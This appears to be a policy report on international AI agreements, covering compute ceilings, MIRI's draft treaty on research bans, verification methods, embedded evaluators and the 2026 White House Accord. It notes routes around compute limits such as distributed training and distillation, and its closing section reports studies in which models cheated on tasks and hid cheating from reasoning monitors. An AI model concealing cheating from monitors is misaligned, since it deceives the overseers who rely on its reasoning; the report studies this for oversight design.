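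If this is right, part of the measured progress would stop under a ceiling. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. Each is twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, whatever its size. When developers train each model with more compute than the last, the series seems to gain 63 percent a year in efficiency over the LSTM, but it gains nothing over the ordinary transformer. A fixed ceiling would stop the growth in compute and therefore the apparent gain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same point with a deliberately extreme model, in which better algorithms eventually stop helping if compute stays fixed.

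However, the largest of these experiments used only about 10^18 FLOP, so the 2023 figure requires extrapolating across several orders of magnitude. Epoch AI also points out that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and better data probably explains that more easily than scale does.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), by Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han, supports the importance of data. They trained small models with the published methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and newer methods by a factor of 3.7. The combined gain was only a factor of 1.57 a year, and at that rate the 10^24 ceiling would last about ten years. Planning on ten years would be unwise, because the runs were too small to show gains that appear at scale and the experiment left out post-training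 and synthetic data (text that AI models write for other models to train on).

### Whether a cap slows the progress that erodes it

Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so a cap might slow algorithmic progress and therefore remain effective for longer. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined this possibility using 36 pretraining innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, he added up the FLOP used in the original paper's experiments and recorded the combined speed of the hardware. The transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips.

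Barnett then asked which innovations researchers could still have made under a cap. Either a limit equal to the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, or a limit of eight H100s would have allowed about half of them. Nine of the 36 needed almost no FLOP because they are faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, but testing them can still require a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a technique for training on many chips at once, used hardware about as fast as 50 H100s. A limit on chips can therefore block research that a limit on FLOP would permit.

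Barnett, who works at MIRI, concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, but he expects them to matter more later. Among innovations that needed substantial compute, the amount required grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continues, the median such innovation in 2028 will require 10^24 FLOP, and the median hardware requirement will be equivalent to about 1,000 H100s.

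His FLOP cap is stricter than a per-run ceiling of the same size, and would do more to slow innovation, because it covers all the compute a researcher uses in a given period. Under a per-run ceiling of 10^24, a laboratory could spend 10^24 FLOP on a thousand experiments of 10^21 each, and under MIRI's draft none of them would need approval.

Some gaps in the dataset make caps look weaker than they are. Barnett counted the experiments in published papers, so he missed failed attempts and much of the later work that checks whether an idea holds up in large models. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale. Other gaps make caps look stronger than they are, because researchers short of compute would run smaller experiments and abandon bad ones sooner. The study also leaves out post-training and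 the private methods of companies such as OpenAI, and it is hard to say whether those omissions make caps look weaker or stronger.

Counting innovations also gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the transformer. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, the transformer alone accounts for 72 percent of the gains on a logarithmic scale. Researchers could have invented it under either of Barnett's caps, but they might not have recognised its importance. Gundlach and colleagues argue that such methods can look modest in small runs, so limits on compute make them harder to discover and to use. They conclude that regulatory limits may slow algorithmic progress substantially.

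The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Inventing a method has often taken little compute, while getting its full benefit has taken large runs. If a cap prevented half of future progress, measured logarithmically, a yearly factor of 3 would become about 1.7, and the ceiling in the example would last 8.4 years rather than 4.2. That is a large improvement, but the ceiling would still eventually fail. Both Barnett and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also predict that researchers under a lasting limit will look for methods that make better use of small runs, and those methods would undermine a ceiling fastest.

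### What a count of training FLOP misses

Developers can also make a finished model more capable by letting it compute for longer on each question. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to such "reasoning" models improved capabilities about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have, though the models cost much more to run. At g = 3, one more improvement of that size would shorten the ceiling's useful life from 4.2 years to 2.1. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* confirms that these methods raise capabilities after training, when a ceiling on training no longer applies.

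How much this matters depends on the cost of running the models. *The Closing Window* says that a model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. It adds that dangerous amounts of inference may still require a large cluster, which inspectors would already be watching. Scher doubts that cost will protect anyone, and cites a paper in which language models produced working cyberattack code for about $24 per success. The critic in the comments replied that running costs matter for the hardest tasks models can do. Both could be right, since causing a catastrophe could cost far more than attacking one computer.

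Distributed training weakens the hardware limit because it lets several sites work on one model. *The Closing Window* calls it one of the main ways to train a dangerous model on clusters too small for monitoring, but does not measure how well it would work. Ten clusters of 16 H100s that worked together without losing efficiency would reach 10^24 FLOP in 73 days, instead of the two years one cluster would take. MIRI's draft counts them as a single illegal cluster, so the difficulty is detecting them. Internet providers could look for suspicious data transfers, but *The Closing Window* warns that a competent adversary might disguise them.

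In distillation, developers use a large model to train a small one, and they usually count only the small model's compute. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI describes, kept 97 percent of the original model's capabilities and took 3 percent of the compute. A ceiling that counts in the same way would let a developer leave much of the compute uncounted. Including the large model's compute would close that gap in principle, but inspectors would have to find out where the training data came from. Epoch AI's 2026 review treats distillation and synthetic data as important reasons why software has seemed to progress so fast, though it acknowledges that the numbers don't fully fit this explanation. The problem is greatest under a treaty that leaves existing models in use, because developers can use any of them to train new ones.

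Small specialised models can fall below a general compute limit from the first day. If a harmful biological model needs only 10^23 FLOP, then D is already below C and the formula gives a negative time. The American executive order of 2023, since revoked, addressed this with a lower threshold for biological models, as Heim (2024) describes in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*. Developers had to notify the government of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the models were trained mainly on biological sequences. When Heim wrote, one biological model appeared to have passed the lower threshold, and no publicly known model had reached the higher one. The gap has also narrowed for general-purpose models since then. Epoch AI's 2026 review finds that gpt-oss-20b, an open model OpenAI released five years after GPT-3, does substantially better than GPT-3 on a test of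 general knowledge with the same training compute.

### Lowering the ceiling

Governments can respond by lowering the ceiling, if the agreement lets them. To keep excluding the same capability, they would have to divide the ceiling by g every year. Similarly, the European Commission may amend the EU's trigger threshold to reflect algorithmic improvements. But even at g = 3, a tenfold cut offsets only about two years of algorithmic progress, and it forbids harmless models that were legal the day before.

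Lowering the ceiling is of little use unless the limit on unregistered hardware falls too. The table starts from MIRI's limits of 10^24 FLOP and 16 H100s. It shows what both would need to be after two years to exclude the same capability and ensure that the largest unregistered cluster would still take two years to reach the ceiling.

| Yearly factor | Ceiling after two years | H100s allowed outside declared facilities |
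|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.8 |
| 6 | 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP | 0.4 |
| 60 | 2.8 × 10^20 FLOP | 0.004 |

At a factor of 6, governments would have to register every H100 in the world within about 19 months. At a factor of 60, the ceiling itself could be low enough to restrict hobbyists. Inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller clusters, which are the hardest to find. Universities and small companies would face the same checks as the largest laboratories.

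*The Closing Window* suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, which could make distributed training harder without lowering the limit on the number of chips. If that failed, the paper favors lowering the chip limit, even though this would be more intrusive. It says compute limits will probably become unenforceable once a single consumer graphics card can train a catastrophically dangerous model. It therefore predicts that governments trying to restrain AI for more than a few months would also need to restrict some of the research that makes training more efficient.

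## Agreements that restrict particular capability technologies

A ban on a line of research takes more drafting than a compute limit set in FLOP. The drafters have to define the research, decide what to exempt, find a way to check compliance and allow for changes as the field develops. In MIRI's draft treaty, most of these provisions are in Article VIII, which restricts research on AI algorithms and hardware.

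### What Article VIII restricts

Scher and colleagues would restrict only research that would "materially advance toward ASI" or make compliance with the treaty harder to verify. ASI is artificial superintelligence, which the draft defines for practical purposes as an AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. The article names four kinds of restricted research:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly increase its capabilities or dramatically reduce the compute it needs
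- methods for training one model across many sites, or for evading the compute thresholds
- advances in manufacturing AI chips and their components
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Restrictions on chip research would slow the growth of computing power. They would also help inspectors, because a data centre with more efficient chips uses less electricity for the same work and is therefore easier to hide.

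The article also covers AI research outside machine learning, such as work on systems modelled on the brain, if that research seems likely to lead to superintelligence. The version of *Article VIII* on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is broader. It restricts all research into paradigms beyond machine learning, and any improvement in frontier methods that would make models more capable or make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use. It has no exemption for narrow applications.

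Under both versions, officials would sort restricted research into a class that governments monitor and a class that they ban. Governments would also have to stop people from funding, hosting, teaching or publishing banned research. A company could not escape the ban by hiring someone in a second country to operate chips in a third.

The compute ceiling needs no such sorting, because the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds it without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so officials don't have to prove intent. For research, the draft leaves the judgment of whether an advance is "significant" to a division of the treaty's technical body, which could also change the boundaries unless the United States or China vetoed the change. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change them immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved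 it.

### Exemptions and approved techniques

Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling, would remain legal as long as it did not advance general cognitive abilities. That condition could be hard to apply. A team working on drug discovery might devise a training algorithm that also greatly reduces the compute needed to train language models. Under the draft, each government would set up a secure system for reporting and containing such accidental discoveries, but the team might not realise what it had found.

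Under a separate rule, training runs large enough to need monitoring but still below the ceiling could use only methods on an approved list. The draft defines "methods" broadly, to include a model's architecture, its training algorithm and the selection or generation of its data. Inspectors would treat an unfamiliar method as evidence that someone had done restricted research.

A list of approved techniques is easier to enforce than a list of banned ones, because inspectors only have to check whether a method is on the list and don't have to judge whether a new method is dangerous. However, harmless new methods also have to wait for approval.

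The approved list doesn't apply to small runs, where many new methods begin. It also leaves out prompting and other techniques that don't change a model's parameters. Article VIII is unclear about these techniques. Its commentary says the ban must cover better algorithms for inference, but the clause on AI methods mentions only training. Negotiators would have to resolve this, given how much extra inference can add to a model's abilities.

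### Why the draft limits research as well as compute

Scher and colleagues argue that if governments limit only compute or only algorithms, developers can still make AI more capable through the other. They describe three ways this could happen under a compute ceiling. Methods could keep improving steadily, by about a factor of 3 a year on the estimate they use. A single discovery could bring years of progress at once, as the transformer did when it cut the compute required by an estimated factor of 7.2. Or researchers could find an alternative to deep learning, the approach behind today's models, that needs far less compute.

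The growth figures in *From AGI to ASI* can be used to estimate roughly how much each rule would slow progress on its own. With a perfectly enforced ceiling and no research ban, a year's progress would take about 2.2 years. With a perfectly enforced Article VIII and no ceiling, it would take about 2.6 years, because algorithms and chip designs would stop improving but larger investment would still multiply compute by 2.5 a year. Either rule alone would therefore slow progress by more than half without stopping it.

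Sudden discoveries strengthen the case for a research ban. In the earlier example, one extra discovery as large as the transformer would reduce the time the ceiling lasts from 4.2 years to 2.4. The argument about new paradigms is more speculative. Scher and colleagues support it by observing that people learn from far less data than current AI does and inferring that much more efficient methods probably exist, but this doesn't show how soon researchers will find them.

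The argument for a research ban is weaker if governments want only a short pause. In the example, the compute ceiling stayed effective for more than a year even under the fastest estimate of algorithmic progress, so governments seeking a one-year delay might not need a ban. Scher and colleagues, however, want a halt that could last for decades. The argument is also weaker if many new methods help only in large training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found, because a ceiling would then hold back some algorithmic progress by itself.

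How much a research ban adds to a compute ceiling depends on how much research it prevents. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level once the work became a crime and investors withdrew, though he calls the figure speculative. If progress fell to a tenth of its previous rate, a ceiling that would otherwise last two years would last 20. But progress might fall less than effort, because the people who carried on might be the most determined and best funded, including some working for governments. If progress only halved, the ceiling would last four years.

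### Checking what researchers do

Scher and colleagues think a research ban is enforceable partly because so few people have the skills to advance frontier AI, probably thousands or tens of thousands. They began with the contributors that six developers credited for particular models, a total of 2,708 people. They raised this to about 5,000 to allow for companies such as Anthropic and xAI, which did not publish enough detail. The total depends heavily on whom one counts:

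| Group | Estimated number |
|---|---|
| People critical to frontier AI development | Hundreds |
| Technical staff at top AI companies | 5,000 |
| People attending top AI conferences | 70,000 |
| Employees of major AI hardware companies | 1 million |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions |

The estimate is plausible for people who do this work now, but many others could learn to do it. Scher and colleagues also accept that an alternative to machine learning might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers. A register of today's experts could easily miss those researchers.

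Under the draft, American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on restricted topics or were working on related ones. An interviewee's own government could sit in to prevent misconduct. Officials could also track where these researchers worked and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers could report anonymously, even if they had signed confidentiality agreements, and governments would offer them and their families asylum.

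If a report pointed to a secret site, the coalition could demand access within 24 hours. But every member of the treaty's Executive Council would have to agree to the inspection, and at first the only members would be the United States and China. Each could block an inspection on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives states no right to refuse a short-notice inspection, although Scher notes that no state has ever asked for one. The veto might persuade the United States and China to sign, but it weakens the check on the two states most able to run a secret project.

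Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance with a research ban or make violations less likely. He regards whistleblowers and intelligence gathering as the best ways to find secret projects. Paying whistleblowers could encourage them to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, gives them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Known AI companies could be easier to monitor, because an AI system could scan their code for forbidden work and pass only suspicious findings to human inspectors.

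Scher ranks these methods by informal judgement, so the catalogue is better evidence of what governments could try than of what would work. Some methods are ready to use, while others need substantial research first. He acknowledges that a few are weak, such as polygraphs, which have no established reliability as a screening tool. Scher also warns that a government could use these powers to suppress legitimate research or political opponents.

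### Narrower proposals

Other proposals single out one dangerous capability or use. By early December 2026, few of them had led to any agreement:

| Rule | Status | Who supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear command | Political consensus | United States and China |
| Tests for self-replication | Voluntary commitment, 2023 | OpenAI and other leading AI labs |
| International body that convenes states when AI crosses capability thresholds | Proposed | More than 27 heads of state and government |
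| Verified limit on recursive self-improvement | Proposed | Civil-society groups |
| Common limits based partly on perplexity | Proposed | OpenAI's chief scientist and chief executive |

The clearest case of states agreeing on a restriction concerns nuclear weapons. *Guardrails for the machine age*, an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, describes a consensus to keep nuclear command and control strictly under human authority. This is easier to accept than a research ban because it restricts only a use of AI, so each country can still develop whatever systems it likes. Each also has its own reasons not to let a machine start a nuclear war. Verifying compliance would presumably be very difficult, since neither country is likely to open its command systems to inspectors.

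Negotiations on a narrow subject can still fail. The Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), a campaign group's statement on talks about autonomous weapons, calls for moving the issue to another forum.

Campaigners also want red lines, meaning capabilities or behaviour that no developer may allow. One candidate is self-replication, in which an AI system copies itself. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* sets out voluntary commitments that the White House coordinated in 2023, which include testing for this ability. The commitments apply only to models more powerful than any available at the time, and the companies did not promise to stop development if they found self-replication.

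The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. A year later, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a statement calling for control of frontier AI models (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). They ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, help verify them and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed" (Asianet Newsable, *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*, 2026).

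According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), 22 leaders endorsed the statement at its launch, but the leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France did not. The statement is not binding and sets no thresholds. Even if governments carried it out in full, crossing a threshold would lead to a meeting, but not necessarily to a ban.

Calls to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, became more common in 2026. In July, more than 1,000 employees of leading American AI companies asked the US government to support international mechanisms for controlling the pace of automated AI development. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν από τις ΗΠΑ συντονισμό για τον ρυθμό ανάπτυξης της AI* (2026) reports that the employees did not ask for an immediate pause. It adds that a workable system would need rules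 for what triggers a slowdown, who certifies compliance and when the limits end.

In September, AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) urged governments to replace companies' own limits on recursive self-improvement (RSI) with a common threshold that independent experts could verify. Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, wanted companies to limit RSI immediately. Neither proposal has become an agreement between states.

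In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits they would not cross until they could better understand and monitor AI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* explains that the limits could be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed the idea. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that he said discussing perplexity could further the goals of the voluntary White House Accord, which six technology companies had signed in September.

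Unlike a limit in FLOP, a limit on perplexity would not loosen as training methods improved. But a model can gain new skills without becoming better at predicting text, so a limit on perplexity alone would probably miss some dangerous systems. Pachocki wanted to combine perplexity with other measurements. He did not say what the first limit should be or when it should take effect.

Scher suggests a more specific rule to stop AI from automating AI research. Code could make up no more than 5 percent of a model's training data, and the finished model would have to score below a set level on tests of AI research ability. The rule would also mean losing useful programming assistants. A low score doesn't prove that a model lacks the ability, because further training may bring it out. Scher accepts that nobody can yet reliably determine the upper limit of what a model can do.

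### Objections to restricting research

Researchers who can't tell whether a project is legal may abandon it, even if officials would have allowed it. Wording such as "materially advance toward ASI" makes this more likely, especially if violators could go to prison, which Scher considers plausible. Under the draft, researchers could ask the technical body for a ruling. Scher adds that high-risk organisations could register their plans in advance, and that automated screening could be much faster than today's reviews of clinical trials. These measures would reduce the uncertainty, but he acknowledges that it is inherently hard to predict where research will lead.

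Article VIII's authors have acknowledged that they don't yet have good answers about its details. Scher's paper on verification also leaves open which research an agreement should restrict. This gap is serious because nobody can estimate how much harmless work the ban would stop until they know what it covers. One possible test is to restrict methods that still work well in other fields. This would exempt a model built around the details of protein chemistry, but it would restrict many general improvements in statistics, including harmless ones.

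More precise wording would be easier to follow but would go out of date sooner. Scher and colleagues warn that a treaty restricting only machine learning might encourage researchers to develop new kinds of AI outside the definition. Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, expects any standard agreed now to need revisiting within a year or two. The draft deals with this by letting the technical body change the definition. This is reasonable if the United States and China cooperate, but either could veto a change that hurt its own companies. Precise rules seem most practical for well-understood threats to verification, such as training one model across many sites.

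Nuclear research offers a partial precedent for letting officials decide what a restriction covers. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when a private citizen produced it, and let an agency decide what people could publish. Courts have not settled whether this violates the constitutional protection of free speech, because the government dropped a case in 1979 that might have settled it. The comparison with AI is imperfect. A talk on the MIRI treaty, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, points out that private companies do most AI development, that more useful AI is also more dangerous, and that people do not yet universally regard AI as a threat.

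Research is also harder to observe than hardware. About half of the innovations in Barnett's study needed less computing power than eight H100s, and Scher considers clusters of that size effectively undetectable. But he argues that proving an idea at scale takes more chips, and training a powerful model takes even more. A small secret laboratory would therefore be tempted to use a declared data centre, where inspectors could notice the new method in its training code.

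This reply is convincing for academics and most companies, but much less so for a government with a large secret data centre, which could develop and use a method entirely on undeclared chips. Scher considers such sites the hardest challenge for verification. A research ban therefore relies on the same search for hidden chips as a compute ceiling, although it would still slow progress for everyone who obeyed it.

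The checks on people will also become less useful as AI takes over more of the research. InfoCom reports that people still set the goals and make the final decisions, but Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. Anyone with the weights of such a system and enough chips can run more copies of it. Inspectors can't find these copies through employment records, and a secret project that needs fewer people has fewer potential whistleblowers.

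Scher replies that governments could monitor AI systems more intensively than they could monitor people, with fewer legal and moral objections. Inspectors could have software scan every prompt and answer on declared chips for signs of restricted research, or allow those chips to run only approved models. Users might disguise their work to get past the software, and neither measure would cover a model running on an undeclared computer. It would be easier to stop developers from creating models that can do AI research, or at least to stop the weights from spreading. Once such models were widely available, enforcing a research ban would depend mainly on finding the chips that run them.

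## Agreements that develop or require safety technologies

Governments can also agree to develop a safety technology, or to make companies install one. De Coninck, Fischer and colleagues (2008), in *International technology-oriented agreements to address climate change*, reviewed agreements of this type in energy and environmental policy and sorted them into four kinds:

| Kind of agreement | What members do | Example |
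|---|---|---|
| Knowledge sharing | Meet, exchange results and align their test methods | Carbon Sequestration Leadership Forum, on capturing and storing carbon dioxide |
| Joint research and demonstration | Pay for projects together | ITER, an experimental fusion reactor |
| Technology transfer | Finance equipment and projects in developing countries | Global Environment Facility |
| Mandates and incentives | Require or subsidise the use of a technology | MARPOL, the treaty on pollution from ships |

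The Carbon Sequestration Leadership Forum asked very little of its members. Delegates met twice a year and the budget was tiny. Membership grew from 13 countries to more than 20, including Saudi Arabia and China. De Coninck and colleagues could not establish that the forum directly affected research, although it may have influenced how governments spent their research budgets.

ITER was far more expensive, at an expected $12 billion over 30 years. The European Union, as host, agreed to pay five elevenths and the other six members one eleventh each. Sharing the cost made sense because fusion was decades from commercial use. But joint funding can collapse when politics change. In 1980 the United States, Japan and Germany agreed to share the cost of a plant for turning coal into liquid fuel, but the Reagan administration's budget cuts ended the project.

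The Global Environment Facility had put almost $2 billion into climate projects in developing countries since 1991 and attracted more than $9 billion from other funders, but this was small on a global scale. The money came from aid budgets, and de Coninck and colleagues expected donors to lose enthusiasm if the sums became very large.

MARPOL, the convention on pollution from ships, followed a treaty that left enforcement to the countries where ships were registered. Those countries mostly didn't suffer from the oil pollution themselves, and shipowners could re-register in a more lenient country. In 1978, after the United States threatened to set its own standards and turn away ships that didn't meet them, governments agreed that tankers must have separate tanks for ballast water. Once all the major ports insisted on the standards, international shipping had difficulty avoiding them. Inspectors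 can also see a tank in port much more easily than a discharge at sea.

### Testing, research and transfer in AI

Joint testing by national AI institutes is a form of knowledge sharing. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 and published their findings. Each government paid its own staff, and the companies gave access voluntarily. The institutes could compare methods and the companies got outside testing, but the institutes had no power to delay either model. Similar research programmes under the International Energy Agency, in which each country also funds its own share, developed lasting common procedures for testing wind turbines. Common tests for dangerous AI capabilities could be just as useful, especially if a later treaty relied on them.

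Joint research on verification would be the same kind of agreement as ITER, the international fusion project. MIRI's draft treaty would work better with tools that don't exist yet, such as chip controls that could resist tampering by a capable state. No joint government programme near ITER's scale appears to be developing them, so there are no results to judge. According to de Coninck and colleagues, joint research seems to succeed most often on fundamental questions in which companies don't yet have commercial interests. Many inspection tools probably fit that description. The United States and China would also have reason to share the work because neither is likely to trust equipment that the other designed alone. But paying for the research would not oblige either country to accept inspections.

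Technology transfer has no clear counterpart in AI safety, though richer states could set up a fund to pay for monitoring equipment in poorer states' data centres. The size of the fund would matter, as it did under the ozone treaty.

### Location checks built into chips

A location check is a safety mechanism that a government could require in every exported AI chip. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means that the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't make it arrive sooner. If someone moved a chip from Singapore to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, the round trip to a server in Singapore would take at least 26 milliseconds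 over fibre.

A location check fails if someone extracts the chip's key, and it doesn't reveal what the chip is computing. Manufacturers and their customers would bear most of the cost, while the exporting government would learn whether chips had stayed in permitted locations. The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, proposed requiring these checks for exported AI chips. Nvidia has also developed optional location software, but smugglers would have no reason to install it.

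### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. These commitments resemble self-imposed mandates. The evaluators see information that the company can't publish, such as details of its computing and training, and report on the risks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially.

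Anthropic's main evaluator is METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. METR had already reviewed some of the company's risk reports from outside. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the private evidence it used for one of them, including five passages missing from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions. Outside reviewers like this depend on the company to choose what they see.

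CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question without revealing what was removed. Other evaluators have less freedom. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of a risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

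OpenAI named four assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training.
- METR will assess alignment (whether models do what their developers intend) and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
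- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.

This is narrower than the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme and its choice of partners but concludes that the programme doesn't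 meet Altman's pledge.

Some of the money comes from outside the companies. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised around $71 million in commitments over six months, partly for risk assessments. This funding helps its independence, but Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their evaluators, and both chose METR. The companies benefit too, because outside assessors may find faults that their own staff missed. In a pilot review at OpenAI before the September pledges, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in the company's monitoring of its agents (The Straits Times, *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*). However, they had not verified OpenAI's fixes and could publish only a summary.

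Neither pledge is legally binding. An evaluator's main power is to publish, so the terms of publication matter as much as access. According to CNA, both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Under Anthropic's final terms with METR, the public can learn that a dispute exists, which is an improvement over letting the company edit the report unchallenged.

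### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes much of the one-page text, which describes four layers of controls for each company:

1. Internal controls monitor the models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
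2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

None of the layers limits compute or capability, or specifies when a company must stop training a model. The Accord also leaves each company to find its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. Two companies could therefore pass audits after very different tests.

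Nothing in the Accord is legally enforceable. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* was written by someone who used to negotiate security agreements with companies for the US committee that screens foreign investment. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. The Accord says "we believe each company should implement" the four layers, and the article argues that a government lawyer would strike out both "believe" and "should" because nobody can show that a company has broken such a promise. The companies use "will" only for a commitment to meet regularly and set standards. The Accord ends with a firmer statement that the companies "are committed to doing this", but it sets no penalty for a company that doesn't.

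The administration has since added some deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place by the end of 2026. They also committed to minimum internal standards for the controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the same day. The deadlines are still voluntary, but they make missed commitments easier to notice. In January, anyone can ask whether a company has hired an auditor, though knowing who the auditor is won't show them how much it can inspect.

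Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says a new government interagency group, the Super Intelligence Force, is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation on 4 October. The Accord says it may make sense to turn the four layers into law over time.

The Accord's effect so far is hard to judge. OpenAI says its embedded assessments support its commitments under the Accord, but Altman had promised a stronger version 17 days before the signing. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI mentioned the Accord but not Altman's pledge. A weak common standard can give a company a respectable reason to do less than it had offered. The Accord could still do some good if it leads other signatories to hire auditors they would not otherwise have hired.

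### Cheap agreements and effective ones

Governments are willing to join agreements to share knowledge because joining requires so little of them. A government can attend every meeting and then do nothing with what it learns. Joint research may produce a useful tool, but it doesn't require anyone to use it. De Coninck and colleagues therefore found that such agreements would probably do little on their own to cut emissions, although they can be good value for the small sums involved. Sharing also becomes harder as the knowledge gets closer to a commercial product, because companies want to protect it. Evaluators at AI companies have met the same obstacle, because the details that matter most for judging a model's risks can also be its most valuable trade secrets.

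A mandate changes what companies do, so it can reduce risk directly, but it also costs more, which makes states slower to accept it. One advantage, according to De Coninck and colleagues, is that a common standard can put competitors in an industry on a more equal footing. An AI company that pays for extensive monitoring alone may lose ground to its rivals, but this risk is smaller if they all have to do the same.

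A mandate helps only where the required technology is used. The separate ballast tanks required by MARPOL didn't reduce pollution from factories, and a safeguard in one company's models doesn't protect anyone from a model that lacks it. Governments may also choose the wrong technology, or keep requiring it after a better one appears. Critics of MARPOL argued that limits on oil discharges would have achieved the same reduction more cheaply than separate tanks. Governments later replaced the tank requirement with one for double hulls, so a mandate can change if the agreement's members are willing to amend it.

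### The case of written reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer. A second model can read this text and alert staff to signs of cheating or deception. This method costs little to run and already works to some extent, so it is an obvious candidate for a mandate.

OpenAI researchers led by Bowen Baker reported in March 2025 that a monitor caught far more cheating on programming tasks when it could read the model's reasoning than when it saw only the model's actions. They then penalised the model during training whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the model still cheated but stopped writing about it, so the monitor missed much of the cheating. Anthropic researchers found another weakness that year by adding hints about the answers to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its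 reasoning only about 25 percent of the time. Both experiments used models that are now old, so the exact rates may not hold for current ones, but the experiments show that a monitor's reliability can depend on how a company trains its models.

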